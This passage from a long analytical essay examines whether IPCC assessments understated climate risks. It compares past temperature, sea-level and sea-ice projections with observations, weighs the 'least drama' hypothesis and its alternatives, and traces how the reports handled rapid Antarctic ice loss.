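| Warming | First (1990) | About 0.3°C per decade | 0.17–0.19°C per decade, 1990–2010 | Too high, mostly because of the assumed forcing |
| Warming | Second (1996) | About 2°C between 1990 and 2100 | 91% of the projected rate, 1990–2012 | Small |
| Warming | Third (2001) | 0.15–0.20°C per decade | 0.22°C per decade to 2006; 0.17–0.19°C to 2010 | Small |
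| Sea level | First (1990) | Best-estimate curve | Rise below the curve | Too high |
| Sea level | Second (1996) | Almost 8 cm in 30 years | 9 cm | Slightly low; ice sheets low by over 2 cm |
| Sea level | Third (2001) | About 2 mm a year | 3.2–3.3 mm a year | Much too low |
| Arctic summer sea ice | Fourth (2007) | Average of the models | Melt area about 40% greater, 2007–2009 | Much too low |

### How the cases were chosen

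Brysse and colleagues relied on comparisons that other people had already published rather than sampling IPCC projections, and scientists have more reason to write about a surprise than about a projection that came true. Brysse and colleagues also admit that their cases are a small part of all climate projections. A fairer test would check every numerical, dated projection in a report. Hausfather and colleagues came closer to this by searching for every early paper that gave both future temperatures and future forcings, and they included projections that failed.

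The four studies also overlap heavily. They cover much the same years, and three report the same fast rise in sea level. Brysse and colleagues call the *Copenhagen Diagnosis* an independent analysis by a different group, but the author list in GEOMAR's *Climate Scientists issue the Copenhagen Diagnosis* includes Stefan Rahmstorf and Richard Somerville, who had both worked on the 2007 paper. If errors were equally likely in either direction, there would be a one in 16 chance that four independent tests all showed the projections were too low. When the tests share their data, the chance is closer to one in two, so their agreement is not evidence that the projections were biased.

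Some of the supposed underestimates are not failed climate projections. Emissions before the financial crisis tracked the top of the IPCC's scenarios, and Brysse and colleagues suggest that this fits the pattern. But emissions depend on economies and governments, and the IPCC had deliberately not said which scenario was most likely. The upper ocean also took up 50% more heat between 1963 and 2003 than earlier calculations had indicated, but this is a revised estimate of the past. It may help explain the error in sea level but is not a second error. The *Copenhagen Diagnosis* also noted that no IPCC projection included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. This omission does point toward understatement, but nobody has measured how much it affected any projection.

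The successes are harder to judge because some of the temperatures were already known when the projections were published. The projections in the 1995 and 2001 reports, for example, start in 1990. In *Verification of IPCC Temperature Forecasts 1990, 1995, 2001, and 2007* (2008), Pielke suspected that the IPCC had adjusted each report's projection toward recent measurements. Rahmstorf and colleagues had addressed this concern a year earlier, writing that nobody tunes the models to the latest temperatures and that global sea-level data were not yet available. Hausfather and colleagues avoided most of the problem by starting each comparison in the year of publication, and the temperature projections still did well.

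Critics and defenders can disagree about what a report projected. Pielke read the 1990 projection, as updated in 1992, as 0.6°C of warming by 2007. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt told him the figure was too high, and Pielke accepted that it might be as low as 0.45°C. If his 2013 calculation used the same curve, that change alone would raise the ratio of measured to projected warming from 47% to about 63%.

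### Why hindsight cannot score a 1% chance

All these comparisons concern best estimates, so they don't show whether the IPCC gave disasters enough probability. Even ten projections without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the chance of disaster was 1% rather than 5%. A single disaster would shift the odds by a factor of five toward the higher figure, but that evidence would come too late to serve as a warning.

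More trials would help, but collecting enough of them would take too long. An observer who starts with even odds between a 1% chance and a 5% chance would need 73 independent trials without a disaster to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 1%. If each trial were a 30-year projection, that would take about 2,200 years. Testing several variables at once adds less evidence than it seems to, because a climate that is more sensitive than expected would raise temperatures, expand the oceans and melt ice at the same time.

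A few decades of warming also provide limited evidence about high climate sensitivity, because the ocean delays part of the warming. Suppose the ocean absorbs 0.7 watts per square metre for each degree of surface warming. In a simple energy-balance model, doubling carbon dioxide would then produce about 1.9°C of warming in the short run if the climate sensitivity is 3°C, and about 2.8°C if it is 6°C. The eventual warming is twice as large in the second case, but the early warming is only about 47% larger. Uncertainty about aerosols can hide much of that difference.

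Tipping points are even harder to test this way. Hausfather and colleagues assume that warming rises in proportion to forcing, which is reasonable for the last few decades but might not hold beyond a tipping point. A model could reproduce every year of warming so far and still be badly wrong about an ice sheet or forest that has not yet reached its threshold.

A best estimate that was too low also does not prove that a report understated the probability of extreme outcomes. The 2001 central projection of sea-level rise was too low, but measurements stayed at the upper edge of the report's widest range, so a coastal planner who prepared for that edge would have been ready. Arctic sea ice is more troubling because it retreated further than any model in the 2007 report projected. The spread of a set of models is not a probability range, and the IPCC did not promise that the outcome would fall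 within it, but a reader who took the fastest-melting model as the worst case would have been wrong by 2009.

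## What might push assessment authors toward the less alarming statement?

Past IPCC projections were too low for Arctic sea ice and, in 2001, for sea level, but a low projection does not reveal why its authors got it wrong. Brysse and colleagues blame the culture of science. Their hypothesis of "erring on the side of least drama" amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. Scientists prize restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one.
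2. Evidence about the worst outcomes is usually still incomplete when an assessment is due.
3. Authors therefore soften or leave out some dramatic conclusions that have as much support as the mild ones they print.
4. Groups do this at least as much as individuals, so assessments understate the danger on average.

Scientists are often right to demand more evidence for a surprising claim. Suppose a scientist starts by giving a mild outcome a 50% chance and a drastic one a 5% chance. For each, she then finds evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the outcome will happen as if it won't. The chance of the mild outcome rises to 91%, but that of the drastic one rises to only 34%, so she should treat them differently. She is biased only if she then leaves out the drastic outcome, as though its chance were zero. Brysse and colleagues therefore have to show that scientists treat dramatic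 claims more sceptically than the odds justify.

Critics have proposed at least six reasons why authors might be. Each would leave a different trace.

| Proposed cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Norms of restraint | The same caution in fields with no politics or industry involved |
| Fear of crying wolf | More caution after a public false alarm |
| Attacks from outside | More caution on the topics that critics attack |
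| Avoiding false positives | Less understatement as records get longer |
| Anchoring on old estimates | New estimates too close to old ones, whether those were high or low |
| The need for agreement | Group statements milder than the members' own estimates |

### Restraint, false positives and anchoring

The best evidence for a general norm of restraint comes from a debate among geologists in the 1980s and 1990s over whether a giant meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. Many geologists resisted the idea, even though no industry stood to lose from the answer. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that his colleagues would favour a hypothesis that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". Brysse and colleagues trace this attitude to the nineteenth century, when geologists came to associate sudden catastrophes with miracles and gradual change with proper science. They also suggest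 that women may be penalised more than men for sounding alarmed, but leave that question for future research.

Geologists accepted that an impact killed the dinosaurs about a decade after the idea was proposed, once they had identified a crater of the right age in Mexico. Their restraint only delayed the conclusion, but a ten-year delay can keep a danger out of one or two assessments with closing dates. The dinosaur debate is also a single case, in which the astonishing hypothesis turned out to be true. The same restraint seems wise in the case of cold fusion, which was also an astonishing claim.

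Statistical convention also encourages caution. Researchers usually claim an effect only if chance alone would produce data at least as strong less than 5% of the time. This limits false positives (Type 1 errors), in which they report an effect that does not exist, but it can lead to false negatives (Type 2 errors), in which they miss a real one. Suppose a short satellite record suggests that a glacier has sped up by 10%, with a standard error of 6%. The estimate would have to be about 12% to pass the usual test. A researcher could correctly report "no significant change", but a reader who took this to mean "no change" would be replacing a best estimate of 10% with zero.

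Requiring strong evidence before rejecting a default assumption can favor either the milder or the more alarming view. When the default was that people had not yet changed the climate, this convention held back alarming claims. Once scientists treat a certain amount of warming as the default, it keeps weak evidence of slower warming from changing that figure.

Anchoring, the habit of staying too close to an earlier figure, can also work in both directions, since it leads to understatement only if the earlier figure was too low. Brysse and colleagues worry that the familiar 3°C estimate of climate sensitivity led scientists to discount a 2005 experiment that gave nearly a 5% chance of more than 8°C. But later evidence has lowered the top of the likely range, so discounting that result now looks reasonable.

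### The Arctic ozone warning of 1992

Brysse and colleagues' main example of the fear of crying wolf is a NASA warning about the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In January 1992, scientists on a NASA airborne mission found unusually high levels of chlorine monoxide above the Arctic. This compound can destroy ozone once sunlight returns in spring. In early February, NASA announced that a major ozone hole, like the one over Antarctica, could open over the Arctic within months.

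The late winter was warmer than expected. The reactions that destroy most polar ozone take place on the particles of high, very cold clouds, and those particles did not form in the warmer air. The Arctic lost less ozone than the scientists had feared, and no hole appeared.

The *Washington Times* accused NASA of raising a false alarm to serve an environmental agenda. The *Wall Street Journal* called the episode "another blow to the credibility of the space agency". Melvyn Shapiro, a scientist at the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". An unnamed NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

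The chemistry behind the warning was sound. In 2011, after an unusually long spell of extreme cold, the Arctic did develop an ozone hole comparable to those of some Antarctic years. NASA's forecast had failed because NASA could not predict the weather months ahead.

People who warn of improbable events will usually look wrong even when their probabilities are right. Critics can name the author and date of each false alarm, but if nobody gives a warning, it is much harder to say who should have. This would make scientists more cautious about tail risks than about central projections.

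Brysse and colleagues interviewed ozone scientists about whether such caution had spread to climate reports. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, described a "crying wolf principle" by which people stop believing anyone who warns too often. He also said scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios had been worse than those the reports printed. Neil Harris, a contributing author to the Second and Third Assessment Reports, thought every IPCC report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He put this down partly to the treatment of Ben Santer, whom the fossil fuel industry vilified after he led the 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity.

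If Shanklin is right, assessment authors knowingly published milder figures than they believed. That is a much stronger claim than that they were unconsciously restrained, and Brysse and colleagues support it with only two recollections from interviews in 2009. They do not compare private estimates with published ones. NASA's press release was also not an assessment, and had not been through anything like the IPCC's two rounds of review. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, takes the 1992 failure as a lesson in stating conditions clearly. NASA could have stressed that the ozone loss depended on the cold lasting into spring. The public embarrassment of 1992 evidently did not silence the field for good. Schmidt adds that scientists made dramatic predictions of Arctic ozone loss again in 2005, and that these proved skilful.

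### Hansen's "scientific reticence"

James Hansen made a similar complaint six years before Brysse and colleagues. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he recalls testifying in a lawsuit carmakers had brought against California's air regulator. He had said the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who agreed in public. He could not think of one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations.

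Hansen suspects that scientists are rewarded for playing down climate dangers, which he calls the "John Mercer effect". In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could make the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrate. Hansen noticed that scientists who called this alarmist gained more authority than Mercer did, and he believed they also got research money more easily. He says the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his own group after the group published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels. He concedes that alarm may have brought more money to the field as a whole.

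His most useful evidence comes from other scientists. At a 1989 conference, they told the journalist Richard Kerr that most of them would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming had probably arrived. They were uncomfortable that Hansen had told Congress something they were reluctant to say themselves. Yet a year later the IPCC's first report projected too much warming. Scientists can evidently be reluctant to make a public statement and still produce a high projection, perhaps because a calculated projection does not feel like a personal claim.

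Hansen admitted that he could not prove scientific reticence existed. He also thought reticence suited the IPCC, whose extreme care makes its conclusions widely accepted, and he proposed a separate, plainly written study of the ice sheets by the National Academy of Sciences. He later widened the complaint in *Dangerous Scientific Reticence* (Hansen, 2016), calling reticence "widespread and severe". Some colleagues disliked this argument from the beginning, and BioEd Online reported that his impatience with scientific caution made other scientists uncomfortable.

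### Criticism from one side

The sociologist William Freudenburg and his co-author Violetta Muselli argue in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge* (2010) that industries attack findings that threaten them and leave reassuring findings alone. Mainstream scientists try to be fair even to views they disagree with, so they accept the reassuring findings too readily, although those findings have had less scrutiny. In their account, the consensus can drift this way whatever scientists' temperaments are, and even if no individual is prejudiced.

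The idea comes from Paul Hirt's history of logging on US public land. Timber interests, often allied with the Forest Service, hired experts to challenge any research that suggested cutting less. Accepted estimates of "sustainable" logging rose to more than twice what later scientists found credible.

Freudenburg and Muselli tested the theory on climate using 137 news articles about new scientific findings, published in four large US newspapers in 1998–2002 and 2008. Of these, 117 reported that climate change or its effects were worse than scientists had thought, 15 reported findings in line with expectations, and five reported that things were better. An earlier study had found that these newspapers exaggerated doubts about the scientific consensus, so Freudenburg and Muselli expected them to favour reassuring results, which would make the theory harder to confirm.

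Freudenburg and Muselli's test was probably an easy one. Editors like bad news and are less interested in an article saying that scientists were roughly right. Freudenburg and Muselli explain that newspapers treat climate policy and climate science as different kinds of story, often with different reporters, so the evidence of bias, which came from coverage of the issue in general, may not apply to the science pages. The lopsided count also doesn't fit well with the record of temperature projections, most of which were about right.

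Brysse and colleagues accept that outside attacks may have had some effect. But the attacks were fiercest in the United States, the IPCC's authors come from all over the world, and the scientists might have resisted them out of pride. They think the attacks matter mainly because they reinforce scientists' own preference for restraint.

### What agreement does to ten estimates

They also suggest that the least-drama tendency is stronger in groups, where authors have to agree on a text. An invented panel helps to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of caution. Ten authors estimate the chance of an extreme outcome. Four say 1%, three say 5%, two say 10% and one says 20%. Their mean is

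(4 × 1% + 3 × 5% + 2 × 10% + 1 × 20%) ÷ 10 = 5.9%

and their median is 5%. But if each author refuses to sign a statement that excludes their own estimate, the narrowest range they can all accept is "between 1% and 20%". This is vague without being low. The middle of the range is 10.5%, almost twice the mean.

A need for unanimity therefore produces a downward bias only if the panel treats high and low estimates differently. If it reports only the lower bound, as "at least 1%", a planner who uses that figure will expect about a sixth of the damage that the mean implies. If the authors decide they disagree too much to print any number, many readers will plan for zero. If they exclude the 20% estimate as an outlier, the mean falls to 4.3%, whereas excluding one of the 1% estimates would raise it only to 6.4%.

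The IPCC's vocabulary can also hide the lower bound. All ten estimates fit "unlikely" (0–33%), nine fit "very unlikely" (0–10%) and seven fit "extremely unlikely" (0–5%), so the whole panel could agree only on "unlikely". That is the least reassuring of the three terms, but its range extends down to zero, so readers would not learn that every author put the chance at 1% or more.

Social pressure might also shift the estimates before anyone starts drafting. The economist Ross Garnaut, who reviewed climate policy for the Australian government, suggested that scientists dislike straying far from the average view of their community. Brysse and colleagues reply that this should move both high and low estimates toward the middle. That is true, but the average can still change. If everyone on the panel moves halfway toward the median, the mean falls from 5.9% to about 5.5%, because the author at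 20% has the furthest to move. Opinions about tail risks are often lopsided, with most people near zero and a few much higher, so conformity may lower the average a little.

### Choosing which mistake to risk

Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk." Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid value judgments about this risk, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. They have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

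A simple rule makes the judgment explicit. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a missed warning and p the probability of the danger. Issuing a warning does less expected harm than staying silent when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed warning and a false alarm are equally bad, a warning is justified once the probability of danger exceeds 50%. If a missed warning is 19 times as bad, the threshold drops to 5%. At the invented panel's mean of 5.9%, a warning is justified if a missed warning would be more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. A scientist who stays silent until the danger is 95% certain is acting as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a missed warning, which is a strong judgment even if she thinks of it as neutral caution.

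Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. The IPCC's likelihood scale works roughly this way, which is useful because the designer of a nuclear power station and the owner of a beach café need different thresholds. But Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 5% is also making a claim, and still has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough.

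Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She showed that the judgments begin long before scientists state a conclusion. When pathologists examined the livers of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, they disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Someone had to classify the borderline slides, and each choice made one kind of error more likely. Douglas thinks values may help settle how much evidence is enough but cannot replace evidence, so nobody should believe a result because it would be convenient.

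Gregor Betz defended the older ideal in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can hedge their statements until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. For the invented panel, that would mean reporting "between 1% and 20%". This works as long as readers receive the whole range. But a summary has room for only a few findings, and when no defensible probability exists, hedging doesn't settle whether its authors should give a rough figure, a description in words or nothing.

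### Studies of real assessment groups

For *Discerning Experts* (2019), Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and five colleagues studied how scientists had assessed acid rain, ozone depletion and the Antarctic ice sheet. They used archives and 47 interviews with 42 scientists. They concluded that the whole assessment process involves value judgments, including decisions about what counts as "dangerous".

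According to Stewart's (2021) review of *Discerning Experts*, the scientists in the book came to prefer international assessments to national ones because they would look more objective. Working in large groups also gave them some safety in numbers. They kept to technical questions as far as they could and avoided anything that sounded like policy advice. Keeping to technical questions could plausibly lead them to favour what they could calculate over what they could only judge, but it is less clear that it would make them prefer mild results.

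The book adds less independent support than its size suggests, because the four people who wrote the least-drama paper also helped write the book, and both works draw on ozone and West Antarctica. Oppenheimer had also criticised the IPCC's 2007 treatment of sea level in print before the interviews. Stewart points out that the book focuses on the United States and makes sweeping generalisations from three cases.

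### Other explanations

Some critics accuse climate scientists of the opposite bias, arguing that alarm attracts grants and headlines. They often quote the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who said that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios". Brysse and colleagues quote the rest of the passage, in which Schneider described a conflict between being effective and being honest, and hoped that scientists could be both.

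Still, scientists also have an incentive to surprise people. Freudenburg and Muselli note that journals prefer results that differ from the accepted view. Schmidt gives examples of dramatic forecasts that scientists made on poor grounds, including imminent losses of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s, based on extending a curve, and imminent global cooling, forecast in 2008. If journals print too many startling results, an assessment that discounts some of them may be correcting an exaggeration.

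Caution about immature science can also be correct. Schmidt argues that scientists can rule out some catastrophes, such as an imminent release of enough methane to change the global climate. The Arctic was warmer than today early in the current interglacial period and during the previous one, and no such release happened. He says that assessments run a few years behind the literature but usually summarise it more reliably than any one new paper. He also finds little evidence that scientists play down the worst cases to keep the public hopeful.

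Schmidt calls the evidence for the least-drama hypothesis "weak tea". He adds that it is hard to debunk, because reticent scientists aren't expected to admit to reticence. It is also easy to apply after the fact, by attributing projections that turn out too low to restraint and treating those that turn out too high as exceptions. Researchers could test the hypothesis more easily if they collected anonymous estimates from assessment authors before the authors met, then compared these with the published text. They could also use the IPCC's published review comments to check whether authors reject calls for stronger warnings more often than equally well-supported calls for weaker ones.

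Schmidt thinks the failures reflect a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning, a simpler explanation that may account for much of the record. Authors include the processes they can calculate and leave out those they can't. If the missing process mostly adds to the total, as faster ice flow adds to sea level, the published figure will be too low even if no author is averse to drama. This would explain why warming projections did well while ice projections did badly. A general dislike of drama does not explain that difference, since rapid warming is at least as alarming as rapid melting. The two explanations are hardest to tell apart when authors could have made a rough estimate but decided against it, as the IPCC's sea-level authors did in 2007.

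## Did the reports leave out the worst sea-level outcomes?

In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the last decade of this century. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because it could not calculate it. Critics have cited the omission ever since as evidence that the reports understate catastrophic risk. Judging that criticism requires understanding how an ice sheet could lose ice quickly. Scientists understand this much better now than they did in 2007, but they still disagree about it.

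### How marine ice could retreat

Most of the West Antarctic ice sheet is marine-based, meaning it rests on rock below sea level, and in many places that rock slopes down toward the interior. Near the coast, the ice lifts off the rock at the grounding line and floats as an ice shelf. A melting shelf adds almost nothing to sea level because it already floats, but it presses against the sides of its bay and holds back the glaciers behind it. When much of the Larsen B shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up within weeks in 2002, the glaciers it had held back sped up.

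Marine ice-sheet instability begins when warm deep water gets under an ice shelf and melts it from below. The Antarctic Environments Portal identifies this melting as a dominant cause of ice-shelf thinning in several regions. A thinner shelf holds back less ice, so the glacier behind it flows faster, stretches and thins, and the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, moves inland. If the rock slopes down inland, the ice at the new grounding line is thicker, and thicker ice drains faster. In an idealised model that the mathematician Christian Schoof published in 2007, the flow across the grounding line grows with roughly the 4.75th power of the ice's thickness, so ice that is 10% thicker drains 57% faster (1.1^4.75 ≈ 1.57). Snowfall does not rise to match, so the glacier thins and retreats again. The retreat can stop where the rock rises or where the sides of a narrow valley hold the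 ice back, but until then it can continue without any further warming.

The IPCC estimated in 2007 that the part of West Antarctica draining into the Amundsen Sea held enough ice to raise sea level by about 1.5 metres, and that all of West Antarctica held enough for about 5 metres. Ice shelves in the Amundsen Sea have been thinning and glaciers there speeding up for decades, according to Skeptical Science's *Increasing melting of West Antarctic ice shelves may be unavoidable*.

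Marine ice-cliff instability begins when warmer air melts the surface of an ice shelf. The meltwater runs into crevasses and wedges them open until the shelf breaks up, a process called hydrofracturing. The glacier then ends in a bare cliff. Ice about 900 metres thick, if it is just about to float, stands roughly 100 metres above the water, and a cliff much taller than that may collapse under its own weight. If it does, and the ice behind it is thicker, the next cliff is taller and collapses too. Because the ice breaks instead of flowing, the front could in theory retreat by kilometres a year. Scientists have watched ice shelves shatter, but nobody has seen such a runaway collapse of cliffs in Antarctica.

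### The choice in 2007

Earlier IPCC reports relied on models built to simulate whole ice sheets over tens of thousands of years. In the 1990s, satellites began to show rapid changes in the Amundsen Sea sector and Greenland that the models of the time did not reproduce, according to Bamber and colleagues (2022). The IPCC noted that some grounding lines had retreated by up to 1 km a year and that this was hard to model. But it also noted that most West Antarctic ice leaves through the Ross and Ronne-Filchner shelves, and that the glaciers feeding those shelves were thickening or close to balance. The fast changes might therefore have been local or temporary.

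Brysse and colleagues describe four options that the report's authors had. They could use the old models and add warnings, publish several rough estimates made by simpler methods, publish only what they could calculate and call it a probable lower bound, or assume that ice would keep flowing at its recent speed. They chose the last option and added 0.32 mm a year for recent acceleration, or about 3.5 cm over 110 years.

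In the same chapter, the IPCC also estimated how the projection would change if this assumption were wrong. If the recent acceleration faded, the projected rise would fall by 2 cm. If the acceleration instead grew in step with global temperature, the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 cm. The IPCC declined to say which case was more probable, but the possible error was five to ten times as large on the high side as on the low side.

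The summary that governments approved disclosed most of this, and anyone who read the whole page containing the numbers would have known that 59 cm was not the worst case. In the heading above the numbers, the IPCC said that they excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In the text, it gave the extra 10 to 20 cm and added that it could not rule out larger values or provide an upper bound.

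### "The Limits of Consensus"

In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had fixed policymakers' attention on expected outcomes, and that governments now needed to hear about the extreme ones. Grist, which reprinted much of the article, quotes their complaint that the IPCC's upper limit for sea-level rise this century was lower than in its 2001 report, and the range narrower. Yet new observations had made scientists less sure about the ice.

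The IPCC's explanation for the narrower range is technical but reasonable. The 2001 report combined its uncertainties differently, and would have given similar ranges if it had used the 2007 report's method. However, this explanation covers only the parts of the total that both reports calculated. It does not answer the complaint that the 2007 range excluded the part that had become most uncertain.

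Oppenheimer and colleagues compared the ice models to early models of the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss from reactions between gases, but most models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles. The surface reactions turned out to cause the Antarctic ozone hole, which no assessment had prepared governments for. A range drawn from several models is too narrow if they all leave out the same process.

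In an interview with Peck (2007), Michael Oppenheimer said that the authors had chosen "to avoid the problem". He pointed to Bjørn Lomborg, a critic of costly climate policy, who was then citing the IPCC's range as he told American audiences that sea-level rise was no big deal. Oppenheimer wanted the IPCC to use evidence from past climates and the structured judgement of small groups of experts, and present the results alongside the model figures.

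Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the physical-science volume, replied with colleagues in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called several of the critics' statements misleading, including the claim that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk, and pointed to the warnings in the summary's text. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that "numbers are powerful" and that people often ignore the qualifications around them. By then the two sides agreed about what the summary contained, but not about whether a warning in the text can correct the impression given by a number in a table.

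The 2007 authors also said in their defence that hardly any published research would have supported a higher number. Two papers that estimated faster rises by simpler methods missed the deadline, though the 2007 authors had seen some of the methods and results. In interviews with Brysse and colleagues, Solomon and two other authors, Richard Alley and Jonathan Gregory, said they had made the best judgement possible with the information they had.

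That defence is good for this century but weaker for the longer term. The 2001 report gave an upper estimate for how fast West Antarctica might eventually disintegrate, but the 2007 physical-science volume gave none. Working Group II did publish a long-term estimate that year. It had medium confidence that warming of 1°C to 4°C would partly melt Greenland, and possibly West Antarctica, over centuries to millennia and raise the sea by 4 to 6 metres or more. The two groups therefore made different decisions, under the same rules, about whether a rough number was good enough to publish.

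O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, attributed the disappearance of the long-term estimate mainly to new observations, but also to new writing teams and a new chapter structure. The people they interviewed never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. This doesn't fit well with the explanation in "The Limits of Consensus", which Oppenheimer also helped write. But authors who take it for granted that they should print a number only when they agree on one may not feel any pressure. The climatologist Judith Curry, who often criticizes the IPCC for overstating risks, reprinted parts of the study in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry 2012). She saw no "shenanigans" and thought the 2001 report had been overconfident, but she also thought that leaving out West Antarctica did not help policymakers.

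The 59 cm figure understated the upper limit even for the processes it included. RealClimate (2010), a blog written by climate scientists, pointed out that it applied to 5.2°C of warming, although the same report allowed for 6.4°C, and that it stopped at 2095. Correcting for both gives 79 cm. Adding the chapter's largest allowance for faster ice flow, 17 cm, brings the total to about 96 cm. This rough sum uses only the 2007 report and simple adjustments to it, without any of the research that came too late for the report to include.

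The report was right not to give a best estimate or a probability for rapid ice loss, but it was a mistake to print a range with a precise upper limit that excluded the largest known source of error. The table could have included the extra 10 to 20 cm, marked as illustrative, without overstating what was known. The harm may have been limited, because other groups soon published higher estimates. RealClimate lists several assessments from the next three years that concluded sea level could rise by more than a metre by 2100, including one by the Dutch Delta Commission.

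### The next two reports

By the Fifth Assessment Report of 2013, modellers could represent some of the faster ice flow, and the top of the likely range for the highest emissions rose to 98 cm. According to the report, only a collapse of marine-based Antarctic ice could push the rise well above that range this century. The IPCC had medium confidence that such a collapse would add no more than "several tenths of a metre". That gave planners a rough limit for the tail, which the IPCC had declined to provide in 2007. If "several" means three to five, the limit was about 1.3 to 1.5 metres.

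Two years later, Clark and colleagues (2015) reported that marine ice-sheet instability might already have started in parts of West Antarctica. But they expected it to affect only a few glaciers this century, and they became more confident in the 2013 range.

The 2019 special report on the ocean and cryosphere, the frozen parts of the Earth, raised the top of the sea-level range to 110 cm. According to *SROCC compared to AR5*, a sea-level researcher's web page, the report's authors had planned to include new simulations of collapsing ice cliffs, which would have raised the top to 133 cm. Robert DeConto, who was running the simulations, was also a lead author of the report, and writing it left him no time to finish the study. His fellow authors left ice cliffs out because there was no finished paper. This is one person's account, but if it is right, the top of the range would have been 23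 cm higher had the study been finished in time.

That decision is hard to attribute to a dislike of alarming conclusions, since Oppenheimer himself was one of the two scientists who coordinated the sea-level chapter.

| Report | Projected rise by about 2100 | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| Third (2001) | 9–88 cm | Assumed that West Antarctica would be stable this century |
| Fourth (2007) | 18–59 cm | Assumed that ice would keep flowing at its recent speed |
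| Fifth (2013) | 52–98 cm | Included some faster flow; a collapse might add "several tenths of a metre" |
| Ocean and cryosphere (2019) | 61–110 cm | Included faster flow but no collapsing cliffs |
| Sixth (2021) | 63–101 cm | Left both instabilities out of the range but described a higher outcome separately |

The first two rows cover all the emissions scenarios in those reports, and the others give the likely range for the highest scenario. The starting dates also differ slightly. Even so, the top of the range for high emissions has stayed between 98 and 110 cm since 2013, well above the 2007 figure. According to the IPCC, the Sixth Assessment included only processes that models could represent with at least medium confidence and used a storyline for the rest.

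### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Oppenheimer suggested structured expert judgement, or expert elicitation, as a way to estimate a quantity that no model can calculate reliably. Each expert separately gives a low, a middle and a high value, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so the experts don't have to agree on a joint statement.

The experts also answer calibration questions, to which only the organisers know the answers. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions, about 18 should contain the true value. If only nine do, she is badly overconfident, and her other answers receive little or no weight. Her answers also receive less weight if her ranges are too wide to be informative. The organisers then combine the weighted distributions, so a well-calibrated expert's high estimate stays in the result even if most colleagues disagree.

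An elicitation that Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published shortly before the Fifth Assessment gave a 95th percentile of 84 cm for the ice sheets' contribution alone. The assessment therefore had a published estimate of the tail available in 2013 and chose not to rely on it. Clark and colleagues explained in 2015 that they had low confidence in such methods.

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 experts and published the results in 2019. For a world 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, the experts' combined median estimate of how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100 was 26 cm, and their 95th percentile was 81 cm. For 5°C, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm. Including the expansion of seawater and the melting of glaciers raised the 95th percentile at 5°C to more than 2 metres. The experts' 66% range for this total was 79 to 174 cm, much higher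 than the 61 to 110 cm in that year's IPCC report, though the experts' range was for a somewhat warmer world.

The IPCC had reasons to be cautious about the experts' estimates. Experts who show on calibration questions that they know the limits of their current knowledge may still be unable to predict the state of an ice sheet in 2100. Experts who have read the same alarming paper may also make the same mistake, and weighting their answers cannot correct for that. The 22 experts answered in 2018, two years after the most alarming paper on ice cliffs was published and before its main rebuttal appeared.

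Even so, elicitation has an advantage over relying on one model. Van de Wal and colleagues (2022) warn that basing a whole probability distribution on a single Antarctic study implies more confidence than the physics supports and may mislead the people who use it. They describe elicitation as one way to include processes that models still lack.

### The evidence on ice cliffs

DeConto and David Pollard published that alarming paper in 2016. They wanted to explain why the sea had stood many metres higher in two past warm periods, about 125,000 and 3 million years ago, because earlier models could not melt enough Antarctic ice to match. They added hydrofracturing and collapsing ice cliffs to their model and kept the versions that reproduced the ancient sea levels. With very high emissions, those versions projected that Antarctica would raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100 and more than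 15 metres by 2500.

*Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections* (Kopp, DeConto and colleagues, 2017) included these results in a wider set of projections, and the median sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions went from about 0.8 to 1.5 metres. The paper also found that present-day ice retreat correlates little with losses late in the century, because different processes drive the two, so coastal planners can't simply wait a decade to see which projection is right.

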